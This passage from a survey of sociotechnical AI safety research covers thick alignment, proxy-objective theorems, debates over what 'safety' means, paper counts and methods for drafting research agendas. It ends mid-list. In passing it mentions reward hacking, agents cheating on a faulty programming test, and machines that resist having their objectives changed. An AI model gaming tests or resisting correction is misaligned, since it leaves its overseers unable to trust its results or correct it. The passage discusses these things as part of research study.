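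Nelson has since developed the question of values under the name "thick alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to act on human values or intentions. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* explains that Nelson borrowed the word "thick" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, for whom a thick description of a culture captures what people's actions mean to them. Besides encoding values into a model, as thin alignment does, thick alignment also examines how people use the model, who profits from it and who has power over whom.

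Nelson gave the example of chatbots in a conversation with the Oxford researcher Caroline Green, *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026). Chatbot companies had presumably done some safety testing before release, but they were racing one another to ship products. People then used the chatbots for therapy and companionship, and in some cases this led to self-harm or suicide. Nelson thinks companies taking a thicker approach would have expected such uses, although they could not have prevented every harm.

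Nelson's model is the research programme on ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project. When a Chinese researcher edited human genes, other countries condemned it almost immediately, which she credits to years of earlier discussion. By her own account, the programme did not stop the researcher, so it is better evidence that such research helps people agree on a response than that it prevents harm.

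### What happens to whatever a proxy leaves out

A result from technical safety research supports part of this case. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a machine pursues an incomplete version of what somebody wants. In their model, a person always prefers more of each of several features of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. The person gives the machine a proxy objective that includes only some of these features, and the machine changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as it can go.

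For example, ten units of a resource might be divided among three features, a, b and c. The person's true utility, which measures how good the outcome is, equals √a + √b + √c. The square roots create diminishing returns, so an extra unit adds less utility when a feature already has plenty. The machine's proxy is √a + √b, which omits c. The starting allocation is a = 3, b = 3 and c = 4.

| a | b | c | Proxy | True utility | True utility with logarithms |
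|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.46 | 5.46 | 3.58 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.74 | 5.47 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 | 3.47 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 | 3.01 |
| 4.95 | 4.95 | 0.1 | 4.45 | 4.77 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 | falls without limit |

At first the machine helps, because the person had slightly too much of c. True utility peaks at about 5.48, when the three shares are equal. After that, every improvement in the proxy lowers true utility, but someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

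The first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if any of *c* were left, the machine could move a little of it to *a* and raise the proxy, so it would not have settled.

The harm depends on how much the person needs c. With square roots, utility stops falling at 4.47, because a and b are still worth something. The last column uses natural logarithms instead, which suit things people can't do without, such as water. As c approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. Each time c shrinks to a tenth, utility drops by about another 2.3, while a logarithmic version of the proxy could never gain more than about 1.02 in total.

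The second theorem gives the general conditions for unlimited loss. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns or rising costs help to produce the first condition. Under these conditions, if the proxy omits even one feature, the machine eventually does harm, no matter which features the proxy includes.

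Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the calculation, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. Every other pair of features also eventually leads to a loss.

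One of two theoretical solutions is to forbid the machine to change anything that the proxy leaves out. With c fixed at 4, the machine can only divide the other six units between a and b. They are already divided in the best way, so it does no harm but no good either. This is hard in practice, because the machine would have to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.

The other is to keep changing the proxy. At the start, an extra unit of a or b is worth more to the person than an extra unit of c, so leaving c out is reasonable. Once the shares are equal, this no longer holds, and the person should switch the machine off or give it a new objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of updating can produce steady improvement, provided the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective.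 If the machine might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

Economists know a similar problem from contracts, which cannot cover everything that might happen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI designer to someone drafting a contract, because both must turn what they want into instructions that never capture all of it.

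### Reading the features as people

At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell gave the same mathematics another interpretation. In it, a, b and c are what three groups of people care about, and a company trains a system on the interests of only the first two. The third group starts with four units of what it cares about and ends with none, so it loses what it had rather than just missing out on the benefits. Valenzuela and Harding conclude that a foundational argument in technical safety research also supports bringing underrepresented viewpoints into the field.

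Members of the audience asked how well the formal details apply to real systems. Several of the assumptions are doubtful:

- The groups' interests are independent. If a translation app becomes more accurate for the customers it was designed for, other people who speak the same language may benefit too. The workshop audience thought that dropping this assumption might avoid the conclusion.
- The system can take everything the third group has. A video site can waste its users' time but it can't empty their bank accounts, and they can usually leave. Laws and alternatives put a floor under the losses.
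- The system optimises as far as possible. One that stopped at (3.5, 3.5, 3) would have raised total utility slightly, though the third group would already have lost a unit.
- The objective never changes. Companies do revise their products when customers complain. They have less reason to respond to people who are not customers, such as applicants whom a hiring model rejects.

Adding up the square roots is also more questionable when a, b and c are people, because it assumes that one group's gain can make up for another's loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work. However, the third group's loss does not depend on the sum, because it follows from the first theorem whatever weight each group gets.

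An argument for counting people's interests needs another premise before it supports including those people in the field. A designer with good information about the third group could put its interests into the objective without speaking to it. Participation becomes important if the designer doesn't know what the group values, or has no reason to care. Experiments are needed to find out whether public input into model values improves matters, because the theorem cannot settle that question.

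### Is "sociotechnical" too vague?

Almost any project on AI involves both people and technology, so a critic can fairly ask what the word "sociotechnical" rules out. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, found that the concept of "sociotechnical AI safety" needs further investigation.

"Safety" isn't much clearer. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Nelson's White House team produced in 2022, counts discrimination during normal use as a safety problem. SB 1047, a California bill, focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. A funder who simply asked for proposals on sociotechnical safety might receive one for a survey of warehouse workers and another for a test of bioweapons knowledge, with no obvious way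 to compare them.

Wang thinks the vagueness is partly useful. Safety works as a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different groups to cooperate on without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, covered both civil rights and biosecurity. But a loose term can also hide disagreements. According to Wang, American export controls on computer chips are mostly about competition with China but also pass as safety policy. People then stop discussing the possibility that tension between the two countries makes a catastrophe more likely.

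A vague term may keep a coalition together, but researchers need something more specific to design a study, so the better reply to critics is to begin with a particular harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published a framework for policymakers to map the technical and organisational parts of the system connected to that harm. Its example is sexual images that people make or spread without the victim's consent, a form of abuse that AI has made worse. Such a map might include the image model, the app that sells access to it, the payment company, the sites that host the pictures and the police who receive the complaint. Researchers could then ask which of these could stop the abuse and why they haven't.

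Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extinction risk, is on the other side of the debate but gave Albergotti similar advice. He said that people who are worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. An agenda that names specific harms is nearly as useful even if its readers disagree about the word "sociotechnical".

### Competition with catastrophic risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for many years, objects to the broad scope itself. He told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making sure banks use it to lend fairly are different problems and need different names. He suspected that some bias researchers wanted to broaden the word "safety" to end work on preventing extinction. Albergotti worries that if the same officials handle bioweapons and the ethnic diversity of AI-generated pictures, political hostility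 to the second task may damage the first.

Nelson answered that "AI safety" had been broad from the start, and that the British government was the one changing it by concentrating on technical problems with future systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* partly supports her, since it found peer-reviewed work on a wide range of risks, but the field's past breadth doesn't settle how a funder should divide next year's budget.

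Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a stronger case for the broad definition. The same technical problem often causes both large and small harms. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which a company talks about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of its current products.

One concern is that their definition could take resources away from work on catastrophic risk. They reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than the alternatives, a field that ranks projects on merit will still put it first.

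This works only if the field can judge merit reasonably well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist, so a committee may prefer a modest, measurable reduction in bias to an uncertain reduction in the chance of disaster, even when the second is worth more. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank higher on merit than other work, so Yudkowsky is right to expect that it could lose funding under their proposal. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how likely the catastrophes are, which a definition cannot settle.

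A funder can limit the problem by setting separate budgets for different kinds of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer more integration and want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. But researchers can share a conference or team without sharing a budget. Sociotechnical research also covers harms that are both structural and catastrophic, such as the nuclear scenario and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions come to rely on AI.

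### If nobody can align the models

Another objection is that social reform is pointless unless the technical problem has a solution. If a company builds an AI system far more capable than people, and nobody knows how to make it do what they intend, better labour laws and a well-funded regulator would not give anyone control of it. On this view, research on institutions should wait, because who controls AI matters only if someone can control it.

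The objection is correct about some research. A study of fair lending, for example, probably won't help anyone control such a system. The objection is also correct about the dependence on technical work. Even the remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fails if the machine prevents people from changing its objective, and making a machine accept correction is a technical problem.

But somebody first has to decide whether to build and release the system. If alignment is impossible, or just slow, the most valuable safety measure may be an institution that can make every competitor wait. The people who switched off Uber's emergency brake had a technical safeguard but lacked a reason to keep using it.

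In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a common wish among his colleagues to find a technical field that is sure to help humanity, so that they need not worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He thinks no such field exists, not even alignment. A model that follows instructions perfectly will also follow a dictator's instructions. Kroll and colleagues likewise hold that purely technical expertise cannot replace sociotechnical expertise in reducing harm from AI.

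Technical and social research depend on each other, but that doesn't determine how much to spend on each. Someone who expects uncontrollable systems within a few years has good reason to put technical work on control and social research on how to delay a release ahead of other social questions.

### Does talk of safety protect the companies?

Critics on the left worry that the sociotechnical approach concedes too much by accepting the word "safety". Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, argues that safety policy tends to produce standards, audits and reporting requirements. These may make a product less biased, but they do not challenge the constant data collection and the weak position of workers that, in Chen's view, make AI profitable. For example, a warehouse could still monitor its staff all day with software that had passed an audit.

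Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. President Truman's administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence" by white mobs. According to Murakawa, this promise made police violence seem legitimate as long as officers followed procedure. Reformers improved the procedures while the prison population grew. The parallel suggests that AI safety policy could go the same way, but a single case from another field can't show that it will.

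Safety rules can also do more than require paperwork. Wang points to the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI because their risk is unacceptable. Wang would keep the word "safety" but argue over its meaning, mainly by asking whose safety a policy protects. Kamala Harris raised that question at the British government's 2023 AI summit, when she asked whether an abusive partner's threats with explicit deepfakes were not "existential" for the woman who received them.

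Nelson sees some room to work with the companies' own interests. They need people to adopt their products, which is difficult when half the public distrusts them, and some quietly wish for rules that would also bind their competitors. These interests could help with product standards, but they are less likely to help with proposals that would reduce the companies' profits or control, which are the ones that concern Chen.

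Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede part of Chen's point. Even on their broad definition, questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm. A company might run a system that injures nobody and still have no right to make decisions for the people affected. Similarly, a rejected applicant may want an explanation even if it would not prevent the next rejection. If people writing an agenda want researchers to study who should own AI systems or how to divide the profits, they should ask this directly, because researchers who are asked about safety will probably write about audits instead.

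## Reading the agendas that already exist

Researchers have been publishing lists of open questions about AI and society since at least 2015. Anyone who drafts a new list without reading the old ones will probably repeat their questions. For each agenda, it helps to note who wrote it, what prompted it, how it divides the subject, which questions it contains and what it leaves out.

### Early lists, 2015 to 2021

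In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial, and thousands of people signed it. AI was moving from laboratories into products, and the signatories wanted researchers to do more than increase its capabilities. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the accompanying list of research questions, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

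Russell is a computer scientist and Tegmark a physicist, but their short-term priorities start with economics, go on to law and ethics, and only then reach computer science. In paraphrase, three of the legal and ethical questions are:

- Which legal framework would best deliver the safety benefits of self-driving cars?
- Can autonomous weapons comply with humanitarian law?
- How should the right to privacy limit the use of AI to interpret phone calls, emails and camera footage?

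Their long-term priorities are all in computer science: checking that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification is the right one, protecting the system from tampering, and keeping it under human control. This may not mean they thought law and economics would stop mattering once AI became very capable, but a funder reading the long-term part of the list would have found no social research there.

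Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) in response to the prospect of AI with superhuman abilities in strategically important areas within decades. Its three parts cover what is technically possible, the politics among companies, governments and the public, and what good governance would look like. Dafoe wanted to know, for example, what might start a race in which countries sacrifice safety for speed, and which institutions could prevent one. He gives much less attention to harms from systems already in use, such as biased hiring software.

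Three years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a prominent technical list by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, gave social questions a smaller place. They wrote it for machine learning researchers, partly because of new hazards from large models. Three of its four headings concern the model: robustness, monitoring and alignment. The fourth, "systemic safety", starts from the sensible point that a model is more likely to fail or be misused if the organisations around it are insecure or make poor decisions.

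But the projects under that heading mostly use machine learning as the remedy. They include research on whether it could detect intruders in a computer network, fix insecure code, or help leaders forecast events and spot considerations they had overlooked. These are useful questions, but they leave out employment, law and the ownership of AI. The UK AI Security Institute's "systemic AI safety" has almost the same name but covers much more, so a reader who compares agendas only by their headings could easily confuse the two.

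### The sociotechnical part of "Foundational Challenges"

The large language models behind chatbots brought many of these questions together again. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) identifies 18 challenges and lists 213 numbered questions. Most of its nearly 40 authors worked at universities. The paper divides the challenges into scientific understanding, methods of development and deployment, and sociotechnical challenges. The sociotechnical part has only five of the 18 challenges but 83 of the questions, or 39%.

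| Challenge | Questions | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| It is unclear which values to build into models | 13 | What justifies choosing one set of values over another? |
| People can misuse models | 14 | How much less expertise does a cyberattacker need with a model's help? |
| Users may come to accidental harm | 7 | Do users get better at judging a model's reliability with practice? |
| Economic and social disruption | 14 | How likely is a monopoly, and what would it do to the distribution of wealth? |
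| Governance is inadequate | 35 | How does corporate power influence universities, policy and research? |

In the part on values, Anwar and colleagues raise a problem that earlier lists barely touched. They suspect that some values are easier to build into a model than others, and that developers may choose the easy ones for that reason. They call this a "technical lottery". If it is real, engineers could adopt the wrong values even if philosophers agreed on the right ones. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the values a company says it wants with the values it has good methods to train and test.

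The questions vary a lot in how ready they are for research. Researchers could run an experiment next month on whether users get better at judging reliability. "Who owns the data created by an LLM?" is partly a matter for courts and legislatures, and more evidence won't settle it. Other questions in the sociotechnical part are technical, such as how to design a watermark that identifies AI-written text. Governance has more questions than any other challenge in the agenda, perhaps because it covers everything from corporate boards to the supply of computer chips.

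The list also reflects its date and focus on language models. None of the 213 questions is about AI's energy use or emotional attachment to chatbots. Several cover bias, accountability and working conditions, but none covers what happens to the people a model rejects, such as job applicants whose CVs no recruiter opens.

### Agents and superintelligence

Newer agendas tend to cover a particular kind of AI. Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* has 12 main questions and 45 sub-questions about AI agents, which the organisation collected from published work and discussions with its partners. It groups them by whether they help policymakers understand the technology, assess its impact, or evaluate possible interventions. Topics include the kinds of work agents will do, their effects on the people around them, and which policies would help.

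Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose partners include large AI companies, advises governments to gather evidence before they write prescriptive rules. It recommends sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. That advice is reasonable when nobody knows how people will use agents, but it also suits companies that want to avoid rules for now. A reader might therefore ask how much evidence would justify a rule.

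Partnership on AI also thought policymakers had time to prepare, because agents were still too unreliable and insecure for wide adoption. That assumption quickly became outdated. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites AI that converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Studies of agents in use are now urgent.

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, look further ahead. They use "AGI" for AI that performs most mental tasks about as well as a typical person, and "ASI" for AI that outperforms large organisations of human experts at almost everything. They examine how AGI might lead to ASI and what could slow that down. They say they cover only technological progress, and they assume for the sake of argument that researchers will solve alignment well enough.

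Their agenda has seven themes and 42 lettered items. The clearest social questions are three items in the last theme: how to carry out a deliberate slowdown, how automated research would affect science, and how AI will affect the economy. Even so, they say the effects of AGI on politics, education, psychology and other parts of society are poorly understood, and call for much more work on them. Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, is a co-author, so they presumably left most social questions out of scope on purpose. Someone drafting a sociotechnical agenda could use their report as a set of scenarios and ask what each would mean for a school, a court or a labour market.

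Organised group procedures produced other agendas, including the one by Curtis and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### What researchers actually study

Researchers may ignore all these lists, but counting papers by topic gives a rough idea of what they study. To compare ethics and safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up 60 risk categories for ethics and 56 for safety, and assigned each paper up to three. Some ethics categories were far more common than others.

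| Risk, from the ethics categories | Times applied |
|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | 843 |
| Lack of suitable ways to measure fairness | 319 |
| Gaps in liability and accountability | 161 |
| Corporate capture of governance | 75 |
| Algorithmic management and surveillance of workers | 22 |
| Emotional dependence on AI | 17 |
| Wage polarisation, job displacement, mass unemployment | 15 |
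| Energy use and carbon footprint | 14 |
| Loss of skills and over-automation | 9 |

Job displacement has been on agendas since 2015, so 15 is surprisingly low. But the ethics papers all came from two conferences, and labour economists usually publish elsewhere. The table is better evidence that these conferences concentrate on bias than that nobody studies jobs.

The safety papers were not purely technical either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied the label "accumulative systemic risks" 114 times and "political destabilization and AI-assisted coups" 20 times. Methods differed more clearly, since ethics researchers often involved the people affected by a system in its design and safety researchers almost never did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left "sociotechnical AI safety" out of the comparison because the term is so vague.

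Their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, shows how much a count depends on the search. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, including the 2015 priorities. They read the candidates, kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk.

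The most common type was "noise and outliers", which included models that fail on corrupted images or mislabelled data. Lack of monitoring came next, followed by systems whose designers had misunderstood the requirements. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which contained the few papers that directly discuss extinction.

The review is weak evidence about how much social research exists. "Robust" is a standard word in machine learning for coping with bad data, so the search was bound to find many papers on that topic. The reviewers also dropped papers whose lessons applied to only one setting, which might well exclude a study of recruiters and a CV-screening model. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before much of the recent work on chatbots and agents was published.

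Larger counts use software to sort papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

Much of that contrast follows from the definitions. Each paper could belong to only one field, and Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A paper on how a chatbot harms its users would therefore tend to count as ethics, even if it was presented as safety research. The finding on where research appears is more informative. Of the 254 papers focused on race, 55% came from three ethics conferences that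 published 2.5% of all the papers, so a survey of the big technical conferences alone would miss most of this work.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading technical conferences for keywords and put safety's share in 2025 at about 12%, nearly twice Silva's figure. The two studies covered somewhat different conferences, and *Brainrot* also counted discrimination, toxic language and factual errors as safety topics. Of about 18,000 papers that year, it found ten on threats to thinking and mental health. Two of these were about addiction, and none were about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people no longer practise.

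A keyword search misses papers that describe the same problem in other words, so ten is probably too low. Even several times that number would be tiny for a technology with more than a billion users.

### Company research after release

AI companies are best placed to see what happens once people start using a product, because they hold the usage records. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and problems. If half of a paper's authors worked at a company, the company got credit for half a paper.

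| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, addiction, flattery and reward hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these topics made up about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The gap is small, so company incentives can explain only part of the neglect. No paper in the sample covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

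These numbers are only a rough guide to research on effects after release. A paper can mention hospitals but report only a laboratory test, and reward hacking often occurs during training. Strauss and colleagues also used two AI models to classify the papers on testing and evaluation. The models classified only about 15% to 35% of them as dealing substantially with systems in use, with little difference between companies and universities.

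Published papers also leave out companies' private research. Strauss and colleagues argue that a company has good reason to withhold such findings because they could help someone sue it. Public research agendas can also change. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a keyword study of OpenAI's output, found that "policy" was most prominent in OpenAI's publications between 2017 and 2019 and then declined. The count by Strauss and colleagues stops in March 2025, and companies have since taken up more social questions in public, for example in the Anthropic Institute's agenda.

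### From old lists to a new one

The first step is to list the old questions in a spreadsheet, one per row. Many entries need splitting, because a single numbered item in a published agenda often covers two or three questions. Useful columns include the source and year, the harm, who suffers it, and what sort of evidence would answer the question. A column for the level of the system also helps, since a question about a recruiter needs a different study from one about the whole labour market.

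The next step is to merge duplicate questions, some of which occur within a single agenda. Under one challenge, for example, Anwar and colleagues ask both whether watermarks would work against disinformation and how to design robust ones. Merging questions from different agendas takes more care, because they can share a topic without being the same question.

| Agenda | Question about work, in paraphrase |
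|---|---|
| Russell, Dewey and Tegmark | Which jobs will machines take over, and in what order? |
| Dafoe | How could job losses and inequality change politics? |
| Anwar and colleagues | How will models affect the number and quality of jobs in each sector, and how can displaced workers move to others? |
| Genewein and colleagues | If the economy comes to depend on capital more than labour, what happens to people's power? |

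The first question and the first half of the third can be merged, as both require a forecast of the effect on jobs. How to help displaced workers is a separate question, which requires trials of training schemes or financial support. The other two questions are about power and could share a new heading. A merged row should keep the original wordings, since a vague summary such as "effects on work" would lose the details that make each question researchable.

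The next step is to mark which questions researchers have answered. The labels "answered" and "open" are rarely enough, because many results apply only to certain models or settings. For example, Anwar and colleagues asked which worrying capabilities emerge in groups of agents but not in single agents. Vaid's experiments on cheating give a partial answer for 2026 models working on programming problems with a faulty test. A good entry would record those conditions and leave the rest of the question open.

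Agendas go out of date quickly, and AI can help update them. Genewein and colleagues' report includes instructions for any AI assistant that summarises it to point out later work that made significant progress on its questions. An assistant can find candidate studies faster than a person can, but someone still has to read them and decide whether they answer the question.

Finally, a reader can look for gaps, which are topics that are missing from the agendas or that appear on several of them but attract few papers. Deskilling looks like a gap to someone who reads only the technical conferences, where Chalkidis and Søgaard found no papers on it. But the ethics conferences had a few, and Chalkidis and Søgaard cite studies from elsewhere on how relying on AI affects thinking. Anyone writing an agenda should search the fields that would normally study a topic before calling it a gap. For deskilling,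 those include at least psychology, education and medicine.

Asking why a gap exists is also useful. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect of mental harms: the law does not force companies to address them, companies gain little by doing so, the harms are hard to detect early, and researchers prefer problems on which they can publish quickly. They offer these as their own judgements and have not tested them. Each reason would call for a different response. If the harm is hard to detect, the first project should develop a way to measure it. If only companies hold the data, outside researchers cannot answer even a well-written question until they get access.

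## Collecting questions from a group

Old agendas contain only the questions that their authors thought of. A recruiter, a software vendor or a rejected applicant might raise different questions about CV screening, so it makes sense to ask them. In a priority-setting exercise, a group follows an organised procedure to collect research questions and cut them to a short list. Most published examples come from health research. *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises* (Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan, 2025) describes the usual steps: organisers choose whom to consult, collect possible priorities from them, and have them rate each one.

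Agendas on AI have mostly followed looser versions of this procedure. Useful points of comparison are whom the organisers invited, how they gathered questions, how they shortened the list, and who wrote the final agenda.

### The Sutherland method

William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, developed one of the better documented methods for collecting research questions from a group through a series of exercises on conservation and farming. *A Collaboratively-Derived Science-Policy Research Agenda* (Sutherland, Bellingan and colleagues, 2012) applied it to how governments use science. That subject had no settled research community to consult, so the organisers picked 52 people from government, universities, industry and non-governmental organisations. Sociotechnical research on AI also largely lacks a settled community.

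The exercise went as follows:

1. Each participant drew up a list of questions and could ask colleagues for ideas. Between them they consulted at least 83 other people and submitted 239 questions.
2. The organisers sorted the questions into 12 themes and asked everyone to pick the 50 or so that mattered most. Only 29 people voted. Eleven questions got no votes at all.
3. At a two-day workshop in April 2011, a small group for each theme had 105 minutes to choose three priority questions and rank three reserves. The groups knew how many votes each question had received and could drop the unpopular ones early. A rapporteur from outside the team edited the wording on a screen that the whole group could see.
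4. All the participants then met to discuss the resulting 36 questions. They settled disagreements by majority vote and removed seven questions. In two further votes they filled the list up to 40, mostly from the reserves.
5. They arranged the questions under six headings and swapped one of them after more discussion. Of the 52 participants, 43 commented on or edited the paper, which went through 64 versions. All 52 are its authors.

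Only just over half the participants took part in the first vote, but it mattered less than it might seem because the small groups could overrule the result after discussion. The small groups also gave every theme the same number of places, which protected unpopular themes but could have excluded good questions from themes with many candidates. The reserves partly made up for this.

Most questions changed considerably between submission and publication. Editing in a group can make a vague question usable, but it can also remove what the submitter cared about. Sutherland and colleagues published all 239 original questions alongside the paper, so readers can check what changed.

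They admit that different participants would have produced different questions. But they expect that another large and varied group using the same procedure would reach broadly similar themes, and they note that this is testable. The test would need a rather different group to be informative, since 40 of the 48 institutions they list are in Britain.

### Proposals that needed a volunteer

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) used a much less formal procedure. The agenda grew out of conversations in 2023, mostly at a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley. The participants wanted the AI safety and AI ethics communities to cooperate more, and they looked for research that both would find worthwhile.

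The 14 authors ended up with 15 proposals. Paraphrased, and under the agenda's own headings, they are:

- Effective AI governance: find ways to combine many people's preferences; design liability law for AI; test which forms of public deliberation lead to robust agreement; design democratic governance that works across borders; require feedback from a wide range of people before release; work out what support whistleblowers need; and build systems whose parts humans can review.
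- Understanding AI systems: make models easier to interpret; study accidents in their sociotechnical context; improve public understanding; develop better evaluations; and examine reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.
- Improving AI's social impacts: measure how AI in social media and chatbots affects users; develop tools that reduce polarisation; and keep AI systems from manipulating people.

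Some of these proposals are close to being projects. For example, the one on accidents suggests writing analysis templates for the AI Incident Database, with Leveson's STAMP as a model, which would help people who study a failure look at the whole system. The one on public understanding is closer to an education programme, with interactive tools, workshops and seminars.

Curtis and colleagues give three reasons for omitting other ideas that came up in the conversations. Some ideas, such as proposals to create public institutions or change the structure of companies, did not involve new research. Some had very little support among the participants. For others, nobody was available to discuss the idea in depth.

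The last rule is practical because every surviving proposal has at least one person who can explain it, but it also favours work that the authors were already doing. The proposal on measuring social media describes a survey by the University of Southern California, where Ravi Iyer worked, and the team's wish to extend it. Atlas Computing and the AI Objectives Institute, which employed several of the authors, were already building prototypes of the reviewable systems that the agenda recommends. These may well be good projects, but a funder shouldn't assume that the participants considered a missing topic unimportant, because it may only have lacked a volunteer.

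The rule against ideas without new research also has a drawback, because it excludes ideas that could be rewritten as research questions. For example, a proposal to create a public institution could have become the question of whether such an institution would work.

Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that the list reflects their own interests and backgrounds. They say future agendas would benefit from experts in social justice, legal theory and international governance. The gap in expertise is significant because the agenda includes proposals on liability law and governance across borders.

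### Starting from a draft

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* began with a draft rather than a request for questions. A committee of eight senior researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, based the draft on the International AI Safety Report and existing agendas, among them the list by Anwar and colleagues. More than 100 people from 11 countries then commented in writing and at a conference on 26 April 2025. They came from universities, governments, civil society and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The final version, which was meant to contain points of broad consensus, appeared 12 days after the conference.

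Working from a draft is quick and lets people from rival companies and countries focus on wording they can all accept. It also gives the committee a lot of influence. Participants can easily object to a sentence, but they would probably find it harder to add a topic that doesn't fit the draft's structure.

The 2025 agenda has three parts. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

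The part on control ends with a single paragraph on societal resilience. Its questions are how to protect economic, biological and information infrastructure from AI-enabled disruption, how institutions and norms can adapt to AI systems that act on their own, and how organisations can coordinate after an incident. Other parts include a little more social research, such as the risk assessment part's field tests of AI's effects on labour, misinformation and privacy.

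The organisers repeated the exercise in May 2026 with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. All eight members of the first committee stayed on, and six others joined. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that July, added societal resilience as a fourth part of the agenda, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

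Part of this growth is reorganisation, as the new section includes monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, which the 2025 agenda had placed under "control". The 2026 agenda also adds new topics, including how to design markets, reputation systems and other institutions for AI agents so that people do not gradually lose power to them. For mental health, it recommends real-world trials with a cautious, gradual release, as in clinical trials.

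Policy research is still out of scope. Yet according to the conclusion, researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives had been too weak to make companies do it. If that is right, research on how to change those incentives should be a high priority. Leaving policy out may have made it easier for competing companies and governments to take part, but a document called a consensus on AI safety research therefore omits much of the research that its conclusion calls for.

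### One set of notes, four lists

*Human Interactions with Artificial Intelligences* (Southwell, Rainie and colleagues, 2026) describes the Human Edge meeting, held in North Carolina in September 2025. The 178 people who came in person split into 23 groups, each with a moderator experienced in social research. Each group discussed one of four subjects and used a shared form to record its most important questions about the role of humans. Four teams each summarised the same discussions, so comparing their summaries can show how much the summarising matters.

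Teams of participants then used AI tools to turn the notes into final lists:

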